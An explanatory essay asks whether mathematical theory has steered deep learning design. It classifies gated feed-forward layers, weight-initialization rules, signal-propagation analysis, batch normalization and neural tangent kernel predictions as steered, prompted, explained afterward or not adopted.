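# Has theory ever steered the design of deep learning systems?

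## What it takes to show that theory steered a design

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a developer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to do a task from examples. Today's chatbots and image generators are made this way. The developer has to make many decisions, such as what values the numbers start from, how far to move them at each correction, how to split a budget between a bigger network and more data, and what quantity training should minimize. A paper that proposes a new way to make one of these decisions often gives a mathematical argument for it, usually near the beginning. It is harder to find out whether the argument also came before the method during the research, and whether it has anything to do with why the method works.

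Researchers disagree about how often theory has steered design. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for the prospects of their own field but acknowledge that developers found most training methods by trial and error and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". In *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)* (2026), a theorist recalls facing the question of whether theory has contributed anything to practice, and separates cases where it guided practice from those where it mostly organized what practitioners already knew. Researchers have the same dispute in AI alignment, where some research programmes begin from mathematics.

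### How a network learns

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each number a layer outputs belongs to one unit, and the layer's width is its number of units.

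Training needs a measure of failure. This is the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. Training starts from random weights and repeats one correction many times:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla L(\theta^{(t)})$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This procedure is called gradient descent, and the number $\eta$ is the learning rate. A learning rate that is too small wastes computation, while one that is too large makes each step overshoot, and the loss can grow without limit. In practice, developers estimate the gradient for each step from a small random batch of examples and often use a more elaborate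 rule, called an optimizer, to turn gradients into steps. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate and the width, that the developer picks and the network does not learn from data.

A network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones, so developers hold some data back and measure the test error on it. Test error equals training error plus the gap between the two. A method can therefore lower test error by fitting the training data better or by narrowing the gap, and a theory of one doesn't explain an improvement that came from the other.

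An experimenter can record every weight and gradient in a deep learning system at every step, as Simon and colleagues point out. The obstacle to theory is complexity, because a vast number of weights interact nonlinearly in response to data whose structure nobody can yet write down.

### A method that came with no theory

Some developers make no claim to theory at all. Noam Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed one part of the transformer, the network design behind present-day language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The ordinary feed-forward layer takes an input $x$, multiplies it by one weight matrix, applies ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix:

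$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2$$

The gated version multiplies the input by two different matrices, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry, so that one stream acts as a dial on the other:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{gated}}(x) = (\phi(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2$$

The gated layer has an extra matrix, so Shazeer cut its hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same as in the baseline. Shazeer scored each version by its log-perplexity on held-out text, a test loss where lower is better. After full training, the ReLU baseline reached 1.677. Replacing ReLU with either of two smoother functions, GELU and Swish, without adding a gate barely changed the loss (1.679 and 1.683). With a gate, the same two functions reached 1.633 and 1.636. A gate with no nonlinear function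 reached 1.648, so about two thirds of the best improvement appeared with multiplication alone. Shazeer also trained each version four times for a shorter period to measure the noise. In those runs, the best gated versions beat the baseline by about 0.05, and the spread between runs was 0.01 or less.

This careful experimental work gives no reason why gating should help. Shazeer wrote of the new layers that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

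The layer caught on anyway. The version with the Swish function, SwiGLU, is now the default feed-forward block in large language models, according to Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, who also offer the missing reason. They study two-layer networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table of similarities between training examples that governs how a very wide network trains when its internal features stay fixed. The eigenvalues of that table set the speed at which training corrects different patterns of error, and the slowest pattern holds up the rest. If $\kappa$, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, then after $t$ steps the training loss obeys

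$$L(\theta_t) \le (1 - \kappa^{-1})^t L(\theta_0)$$

and the number of steps to a given error grows roughly in proportion to $\kappa$. Adding a gate multiplies each entry of the table by the plain similarity between the two inputs. For $n$ random Gaussian inputs of dimension $d$, with a ReLU gate, this brings $\kappa$ down from the order of $n/d$ to the order of $n/d^2$. In experiments with an image model and with GPT-2, a small language model, gated and ungated networks with the same training loss had about the same gap between training and test. On this account gates help a network fit faster and do little else.

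*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) gives a different explanation. A ReLU network builds its function from straight pieces, while a gated one uses quadratic pieces, which can follow a curve more closely, so its error should fall faster as the network grows. The paper derives the expected rates for functions of one variable and then finds them in experiments. In both explanations the benefit comes from the multiplication, which agrees with Shazeer's result for the gate with no nonlinear function. Both could be right, and the 2020 results don't rule out either one. Neither explanation influenced the decision to use gates.

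### Four checks and four verdicts

Shazeer's candour makes the case easy to classify. When a paper does supply a derivation, four checks largely determine how to classify it. The derivation can be a rigorous theorem or a half-page calculation on doubtful assumptions, provided somebody reasoned from it to the design choice.

The first thing to establish is the order of events. The order of sections in a paper is poor evidence for this, because a derivation written after the experiments looks the same in print as one written before them. Dated documents are better evidence, such as an earlier theory paper, a public code release, or the inventors' account of how they arrived at the design. For gated units the order is certain, because the method appeared in 2020, using a gate that goes back to a 2016 paper by Yann Dauphin and colleagues, and both explanations appeared in 2026.

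It also matters whether the derivation singled out this choice or would have fitted many others. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, illustrate the danger with a spoof theory of two well-known puzzles. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets bigger. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on test data only much later. They rounded the networks' weights, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracked test performance in both puzzles. The spoof theory is worthless despite this fit. They argue that an explanation gains no support from matching the data it was built on and has to predict something elsewhere. Likewise, if an argument for a design would have supported a rival method or the opposite setting equally well,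 it did not determine the choice.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient of a method, can test the stated reason for a design. In 2018, Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, and several colleagues recommended deleting the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether the rest still works, as Live Science reported in *Google AI Expert*. Deleting an ingredient shows that it matters, but not why. To test the reason, an experimenter has to keep the ingredient and remove the property that, according to the theory, makes it work, or find a setting where two theories predict different results.

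The last check is whether current training recipes still include the method. Many methods outperform the alternatives on the small problems in their own papers but are never used in a large model.

The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Steered | The derivation came first and singled out the choice, and the choice works for the reason given |
| Prompted | A derivation led to the method, but the method works for another reason or only after departing from the derivation |
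| Explained afterward | The method was in use before the theory that accounts for it |
| Not adopted | Theory made a clear recommendation and practice left it aside |

Gated units fall under "explained afterward", though that label slightly overstates what is known because there are two competing explanations. Simon and colleagues still list gating among the design features they hope a solvable model will help explain.

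### The argument since 2017

The best-known dispute over theory's place in the field began in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, *LeCun vs Rahimi*, 2017). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also argued that theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

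LeCun also complained that the field dropped neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because training was not guaranteed to converge, and that it favoured methods it could prove theorems about. LeCun compared this to searching for lost keys under the street light. This is one participant's recollection, but it describes theory steering a whole field in the wrong direction.

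The two men disagreed more in tone than in substance. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied that the problem was one of theory and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let newcomers learn what experts knew intuitively. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Benjamin Recht (2017) wrote that by rigor they meant better experiments above all, and that "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort. They also withdrew one of the talk's examples of fragile training, which had turned out to be a software bug.

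According to their addendum, practitioners adjust the design of a network until the existing optimizers can train it. A new optimizer that lowers training error faster can then give worse test error, because the rest of the design suits the old one. A recommendation from theory may therefore fail in practice, and earn the verdict "not adopted", without being wrong about what it describes.

Jeffares and van der Schaar complain that theorists put too much effort into explaining oddities that rarely trouble anyone building a real system. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis (the idea that a large untrained network contains a small one that would train just as well alone), at least one of which was mentioned in 149 papers at a single 2024 conference. Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying such oddities, but to use them to test broad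 theories, like the supposed trade-off between a model's complexity and its ability to generalize, and to spend less effort on a separate solution to each puzzle. One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which theory will be useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. That seems fair, though only a track record could show how noisy the estimates are.

Simon and colleagues accept LeCun's history and add what the theories later contributed. Thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and aerodynamics, which developed around airplanes built by trial and error, then made better airplanes possible. In deep learning, they write, theory has begun to help practice through "local theories" of single pieces. Their examples include hyperparameter transfer, which lets a developer tune settings on a small network and use them on a large one, optimizers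 with a theoretical motivation, and data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. They also count scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and compute.

The list is somewhat shorter on a closer reading of the same paper. Scaling laws are empirical regularities, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents in realistic settings. They list what makes one optimizer better than another as an open problem. They also grant that the mathematics behind hyperparameter transfer describes infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain how well the technique works on real ones.

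Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, was blunter in *Quick Paper Review* (2026). Chan found the applications weak and wrote that the main use of this research so far had been to produce more research that "predicts" what experimenters already know. Deep learning engineers had told Chan that the academic theories were no help with large language models. Chan made one exception, for scaling rules such as the maximal update parameterization (μP), which make hyperparameter transfer possible, but discounted it by arguing that such rules can also come from experiments or a toy model. The toy model objection is weak, since a rough calculation done beforehand is still a derivation. The objection that experiments could have produced the same rules is stronger, but dated documents cannot settle what might have happened.

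Three days later Chan partly recanted, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had credited μP to the brilliance of one mathematician, Greg Yang, but on rereading the older papers found that it came from a longer line of research. A group at Google Brain had worked out how signals travel through a network whose weights are still random, and Yang, who collaborated with a member of that group, built on the work. Chan now saw a tradition that had made cumulative progress and predictions that were confirmed in practice. Chan still counted only about one clear application, but thought it less likely to be a fluke. Chan kept the other doubts, including whether any theory explains why particular architectural choices work. Chan also noted that the standard rules for setting a network's initial weights already relied on cruder calculations of the same kind, which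 follow the size of the signal forward and backward through the layers.

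## Setting the initial weights and normalizing the signal

The cruder calculations that Chan mentioned fit on half a page and concern how large the random starting weights should be, one of the first decisions a developer makes. If every layer's weight matrix shrinks the signal a little, a deep network shrinks it to almost nothing, and if every matrix enlarges it a little, the numbers eventually overflow. The gradient travels back through the same matrices in reverse order and can shrink or grow in the same way, so the early layers may get corrections too small to change their weights or large enough to ruin them.

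### Deriving the variance rule

Take one unit with $n$ inputs $x_i$ and output $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Draw the weights independently, with mean zero and variance $\mathrm{Var}[w]$. When $y$ is squared, the cross terms average to zero and leave

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]\;\mathbb{E}[x^2]$$

Each layer therefore multiplies the mean-square signal by $n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$, and $L$ layers multiply it by the $L$-th power of that factor. With 1,000 inputs per unit and weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, the factor is 0.1, so ten layers reduce the mean-square signal to one ten-billionth of its original value. Setting $\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1/n$ makes the factor exactly 1. This assumes that the nonlinear function leaves the signal roughly unchanged, as the S-shaped function tanh does for small inputs.

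*Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recommended the $1/n$ rule. The paper grew out of a 1996 workshop called Tricks of the Trade and offered explanations for tricks already in use. The scaling was older than this explanation. *High Order and Multilayer Perceptron Initialization*, Thimm and Fiesler's survey of mid-1990s methods, describes two researchers who drew weights from a range proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They gave no mathematical justification and chose this range because it had performed best on their speech data. So the dependence on $n$ seems to have been used first and explained afterward.

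The explanation was still useful. As late as 2014, some well-known image classifiers drew their initial weights with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the layer's size. Chintala (2014) retrained one of them, AlexNet, with the 1998 rule and reached the same error in 50 passes through the data instead of 90.

The constant in front of $1/n$ has a different history. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, began with measurements, recording the signals and gradients in every layer to find out why deep networks trained so badly from random weights. They then did the calculation in both directions. Going forward, a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs preserves the signal if $n_{\text{in}}\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$. Going backward, each input collects corrections from $n_{\text{out}}$ units, so the condition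 is $n_{\text{out}}\mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$. Both can hold only if the layers have equal width, and Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

The usual recipe at the time drew each weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$. The variance of these weights is $1/(3n)$, which scales correctly with $n$ but cuts the signal's mean square to a third at each layer, or by a factor of 243 over five layers. In tanh networks with five hidden layers, the new rule lowered the test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on a synthetic task of recognizing shapes, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With softsign, a function that flattens out more gently than tanh, the rule made much less difference and did slightly worse on handwritten digits.

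### The factor of two

Glorot and Bengio had assumed a nearly linear network. By 2015 most image classifiers used ReLU, which is nowhere near linear around zero, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid the derivation for it. If the values entering a ReLU are symmetric around zero, ReLU deletes half of them and keeps the other half as they are, so the mean square drops by half. The factor per layer becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$, and the rule becomes

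$$\mathrm{Var}[w] = \frac{2}{n}$$

With the older weight variance of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit, the mean-square signal halves at every rectified layer. Over thirty layers it shrinks by a factor of $2^{30}$, about a billion, and the typical size of a signal, which is the square root of the mean square, shrinks by a factor of about 33,000. With a variance of $2/n$, the mean square stays the same from layer to layer.

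Kaiming He and colleagues tested the two constants against each other. With the Glorot rule (which developers call "Xavier", after Glorot's first name), a 30-layer network stalled completely, and the recorded gradients were vanishing. The same network trained with the new constant. At 22 layers both rules worked, though the error began to fall sooner with the new one, and at 14 layers the final errors were almost the same (33.90% and 33.82%). The calculation predicts this pattern because the missing factor compounds with depth. But by the same calculation, the signal in the 22-layer network had shrunk about 2,000-fold under the Glorot rule, and the network still trained, so training tolerates considerable mis-scaling.

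The derivation also explained an earlier failure. The Oxford team behind the VGG networks had been unable to train its deeper models when the initial weights were drawn with a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, so it first trained a shallower model and used its weights to start the deeper ones. He and colleagues calculated that in a VGG network with ten convolutional layers, this fixed initialization would make the gradient about 17,000 times too small by the time it reached the second layer.

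The factor of two is one of the field's clearest cases of theory steering design. The method of derivation had been in print for five years, with its linear assumption stated openly, and correcting that assumption for ReLU gives a factor of exactly 2. The 30-layer comparison changed only the scale of the weights, and one network failed in the way predicted.

The benefit was limited, however, because the 30-layer network that could now train ended with an error of 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer one. He and colleagues had removed an obstacle to training deeper networks, but nobody yet knew how to use the extra layers to improve accuracy.

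### Recognizing a bad start

A developer can usually see bad scaling within the first few steps. If the signal is growing, the loss shoots up and the program soon reports infinite values. If it is shrinking, the loss hardly moves. In that case, He and colleagues suggest checking whether weight decay, a standard term that pulls every weight toward zero, is the only thing still changing the weights. Thimm and Fiesler found that in networks with a single hidden layer, weights that were too small only slowed training, while weights that were too large could prevent it. In a deep network, weights that are too small can also prevent training.

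Units can also saturate, meaning they get stuck on the flat part of an S-shaped function, where the gradient is close to zero. Glorot and Bengio saw this with the sigmoid, which squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1. With four hidden layers, the top one's outputs stayed near zero until about the hundredth pass through the data, and with five they never recovered.

Before the first training step, it is safer to plot the signal and the returning correction separately for each layer than to plot the size of the weight gradients, which can mislead. The gradient for a weight is the incoming signal times the returning correction. When the weights are too small, the signal fades toward the output and the correction fades toward the input, so their product can look level across the layers. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find this. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Parameter initialization*,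 give the aim as weights that change at the same rate in every layer, with no layer saturating before the others.

### How deep can a plain network go?

The variance rule follows the size of one signal. The group at Google Brain whose work changed Chan's mind, together with collaborators at Stanford, followed two signals at once and asked whether the network could still tell them apart after many layers. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked with very wide random networks, in which each unit adds up so many random terms that its input follows a Gaussian distribution. Write $\sigma_w^2$ for $n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$, $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance of the constant (the bias) added to each unit, and $\phi$ for the nonlinear function. The mean-square signal $q$ then changes from layer to layer by a fixed rule:

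$$q_{l} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi(\sqrt{q_{l-1}}\,z)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

For tanh, $q$ settles at a value $q^*$, often within four layers. What happens to a small difference between two inputs depends on one number:

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right]$$

If $\chi$ is below 1, differences between inputs shrink until all inputs look the same at the last layer. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, nearly identical inputs drift apart until they look unrelated, which is the chaotic phase. Poole and colleagues were interested in the chaotic phase because it lets a deep network compute very intricate functions.

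In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used the analysis to make a prediction about training. They showed that $\chi$ is also the factor by which the mean-square gradient changes at each layer during backpropagation, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. A signal can cross any number of layers only on the boundary between the phases, where $\chi = 1$. Away from the boundary, the correlation between two inputs approaches its final value exponentially, with a characteristic depth $\xi$. In the ordered phase, $\xi = -1/\log\chi$, so $\chi = 0.9$ gives a depth of about 9.5 layers and $\chi = 0.99$ gives about 100.

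To test this, Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks 10 to 300 layers deep, with a range of weight variances, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With either of two optimizers, networks trained successfully up to a depth of about $6\xi$, or about 57 layers for $\chi = 0.9$, and failed beyond it. The theory predicted the shape of this boundary, but the factor of six came from the data, and they had no explanation for it. They also predicted that dropout, which switches off random units during training, would limit trainable depth at any setting, because two copies of the same input pass through different units and become less alike. Switching off just 1% of the units did limit trainable depth to about 100 layers.

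Their framework did not cover ReLU in general, because a ReLU signal can grow without settling. But the slope of ReLU is 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. The boundary therefore falls at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which matches the rule of He and colleagues.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, applied the theory to extremely deep convolutional networks. These networks slide a small block of weights, the kernel, across an image. Being on the boundary keeps the average stretch at 1, but some directions may still stretch while others collapse, so they gave each layer orthogonal initial weights, which preserve the length of every input. A 4,000-layer network trained on handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps with orthogonal weights, but was still below 60% after 90,000 steps with ordinary random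 weights at the right variance.

On CIFAR-10, though, the orthogonal networks fitted the training data perfectly but did worse on the test set as they got deeper. The theory suggested that this happened because a kernel with its initial weight spread evenly averages neighbouring pixels at every layer, so only spatially uniform information gets through thousands of layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore put all the initial weight at the centre of the kernel. Their plain tanh network of 10,000 layers then reached 99% on the digits and 82% on CIFAR-10. A 2,048-layer network with evenly spread orthogonal kernels had reached about 70% on CIFAR-10.

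The demonstration is hard to fault, since each change came from the mathematics and worked as predicted, but the method was not adopted. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization, which they had managed to do without, probably make networks better as well as easier to train.

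### Why the precision stopped mattering

In December 2015, ten months after deriving the factor of two, the same four researchers introduced residual connections. Each block of layers $F$ now adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

If the weights in $F$ are too small, the block adds little and the signal passes through almost unchanged, as does the gradient on the way back. Vanishing is therefore no longer much of a threat, but explosion still is. If $F$ preserves the mean square of its input, adding its output to that input roughly doubles the mean square at each block, and 30 blocks multiply it by about a billion.

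A normalization layer rescales its input to a fixed size, so multiplying the preceding weights by any positive constant leaves its output unchanged. The factor of two that He and colleagues derived therefore cancels. If each block normalizes its own input, it increases the mean square of the running total by a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. After 30 blocks the mean square is about 31 times its starting value, which is harmless.

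Practitioners still follow the rough scaling but are less strict about the constant. By default, PyTorch, a widely used training library, still draws a linear layer's initial weights from the uniform range that Glorot and Bengio criticized. The variance argument still matters where nothing else corrects the scale. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, scaled the initial weights of its $N$ residual layers by $1/\sqrt{N}$ so that their combined contribution would stay the same size regardless of $N$. How the right scale depends on width matters again once the learning rate is taken into account, which μP addresses.

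### Batch normalization and the reason given for it

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015. For each unit, it takes the values $y_i$ across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ that the network learns:

$$\hat{y}_i = \gamma\,\frac{y_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

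Once training is over there may be no batch, so the network uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ recorded along the way.

Ioffe and Szegedy's paper title says that batch normalization speeds up training by "reducing internal covariate shift". When an early layer's weights change, the distribution of inputs to later layers changes too, so those layers must keep adjusting. Holding the mean and variance of their inputs steady should let them learn faster. The argument is plausible, and the method worked so well that few people tested this explanation for three years.

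In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalization works by reducing covariate shift, the change in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training. They trained three versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10: plain, with batch normalization, and with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every step, so each layer's inputs shifted constantly. If reducing covariate shift were the reason batch normalization helped, the third version should have lost its advantage. It trained almost as well as the second and much better than the plain network, even though its layers' inputs were less stable than the plain network's. Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

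The layer between two normalization layers still has to learn from unstable inputs, which is the harm Ioffe and Szegedy described, even though the next normalization layer may remove some of the noise. Santurkar and colleagues also tried a broader definition of covariate shift, measuring how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update. Batch normalization often increased this shift. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the version without batch normalization had almost no shift, while the normalized version had a great deal and still trained far better.

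Batch normalization therefore counts as "prompted". Ioffe and Szegedy had also listed other benefits, including preventing vanishing and exploding gradients, and the noise test does not contradict those.

The other reason is less settled. Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalization smooths the loss, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step and the developer can use a higher learning rate. In their VGG network, the gradient changed far less along its own direction with normalization, by a factor approaching 100 early in training. Other normalizations that don't hold the mean and variance steady also smoothed the loss, and networks trained about as well with them. The mathematical support is conditional. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a result showing that normalization can considerably shrink the gradient in certain situations, such as when $\gamma$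 is smaller than $\sigma$.

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts the evidence against the covariate shift explanation but notes that judging the whole loss landscape would require knowing its curvature in every direction. It proposes that normalization helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. Weight normalization supports this explanation because it makes the same separation without batch statistics and speeds up training in a similar way.

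*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) summarizes another explanation of why normalization helps residual networks, which is that it biases them toward their shallower paths early in training. The variance arithmetic above suggests how this happens. If every block adds one unit of variance to a growing total, the thirtieth block supplies only about 3% of the signal, so the network starts out behaving like a much shallower one. This cannot be the whole explanation, because batch normalization also helped the VGG network in the noise test, and that network had no residual connections.

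## Predicting training from the infinitely wide network

The rules for initial weights describe a network before its first training step. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, extended the analysis of very wide networks to training. They proved that as the layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide, gradient descent becomes kernel regression, a much older method whose final predictions have an exact formula. If real networks behaved this way, a developer could compare designs by solving equations instead of training each one.

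### From gradient descent to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$ and $\theta_0$ for the starting weights. While the weights stay close to $\theta_0$, a first-order expansion gives

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though not in $x$. The gradient, with one number per weight, acts as a fixed list of features describing the input, and training only decides how much each feature counts. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features:

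$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

Correcting an error on $x'$ moves the weights along the gradient at $x'$, which changes the output on $x$ in proportion to $K(x,x')$. Let $u$ be the list of outputs on the training examples and $y$ the list of right answers. With squared loss and very small steps, adding up these effects gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -K(u - y)$$

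This equation holds for any network if $K$ is recalculated at every moment. It is easy to solve only when $K$ stays constant, which requires a wide network.

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$$

All the weights start at random values of size about 1. The terms have random signs, so their sum is about $\sqrt m$, and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives an initial output of about 1. The derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$ is $\phi(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$, so correcting an error of size 1 moves each $a_j$ by about $1/\sqrt m$. Each move changes the output by about $1/m$, and because these changes all have the same sign, the $m$ of them add up to about 1. With 10,000 units, each $a_j$ moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.0001.

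The kernel of this network is an average over its units:

$$K(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\left[\phi(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi(w_j\cdot x') + a_j^2\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_j\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'\right]$$

With many units, the average is nearly the same for every random start. It also hardly changes during training, because a typical unit changes by only about $1/\sqrt m$. The second term in the brackets comes from the first layer's weights and is about as large as the first term. Jacot and colleagues make the same point about deeper networks, where each unit's output barely changes but the combined effect is significant. So Chan wasn't quite right to write, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, that only the last layer's weights change noticeably in this limit.

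Once $K$ is constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the eigenvalue, which is the property that Lyu and colleagues later used to explain gated units. If the output starts at zero and training runs to the end, the prediction for a new input is

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each training example. This is kernel regression, which predicts by combining the training answers according to similarity. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a ReLU network of sufficiently large but finite width also ends up with nearly these predictions.

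### Lazy training

Making a network wide is only one way to keep the kernel constant. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that almost any model whose output starts near zero will also train with a constant kernel if the developer multiplies the output by a large enough number $\alpha$. They called this lazy training.

A model with a single weight shows how scaling up the output lets a model fit its target while its weight barely moves, which keeps a straight-line approximation accurate. Let $f(w) = \alpha(w^2 - 1)$, start at $w = 1$, where the output is 0, and set the target output to 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight has to reach $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$, and the slope of $f$ rises by 41% along the way. The straight-line approximation at $w = 1$ gives 1.5 instead. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight only has to reach 1.00499, the slope changes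 by half a percent, and the straight-line answer of 1.005 is almost exact.

For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues give a test that needs only the starting point. Training is lazy when

$$\|f(w_0) - y\|\;\frac{\|f''(w_0)\|}{\|f'(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1$$

In the example this quantity is $1/(2\alpha)$, or 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

They then forced standard image classifiers into the lazy regime to see whether the networks would still work. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. A residual network fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. Laziness itself probably reduces accuracy by less than these gaps suggest, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on it. The linearized problem was badly conditioned, so some patterns of error shrank extremely slowly.

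### Does the kernel pick good designs?

Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids slow training. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, layer by layer, and compared it with trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. Neither the kernels nor the trained networks used batch normalization or data augmentation. Half of the designs used pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image before the final layer.

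| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The best kernel reached 77.43%, about ten percentage points above the previous record for a fixed kernel. The network with the same design still scored 5.5 points higher than the kernel.

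For a developer, it matters more that the kernel ranks designs correctly than that it matches their accuracy. The kernel does show that pooling helps, but it is a poor guide to depth. Without pooling, the trained networks keep improving up to 21 layers, while the kernel is most accurate at six and then slowly gets worse. A developer who chose the depth by kernel accuracy would get a network with 64.11% accuracy instead of 75.57%.

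Arora and colleagues nevertheless suggested using kernels for architecture search, the automated comparison of many network designs. The developer would compute each design's kernel on a small sample and keep the designs whose kernels predict best. In their experiments, the accuracy of kernels given only 2,000 training images correlated strongly with that of kernels given the full training set and that of the trained networks. But much of that correlation comes from the large difference in accuracy between pooled and unpooled designs. Among the five unpooled designs, the small-sample kernels ranked the 21-layer design below three of the other four, although its trained network was the most accurate. Arora and colleagues left large-scale tests to future work, and the proposal alone is not enough evidence for any of the four verdicts.

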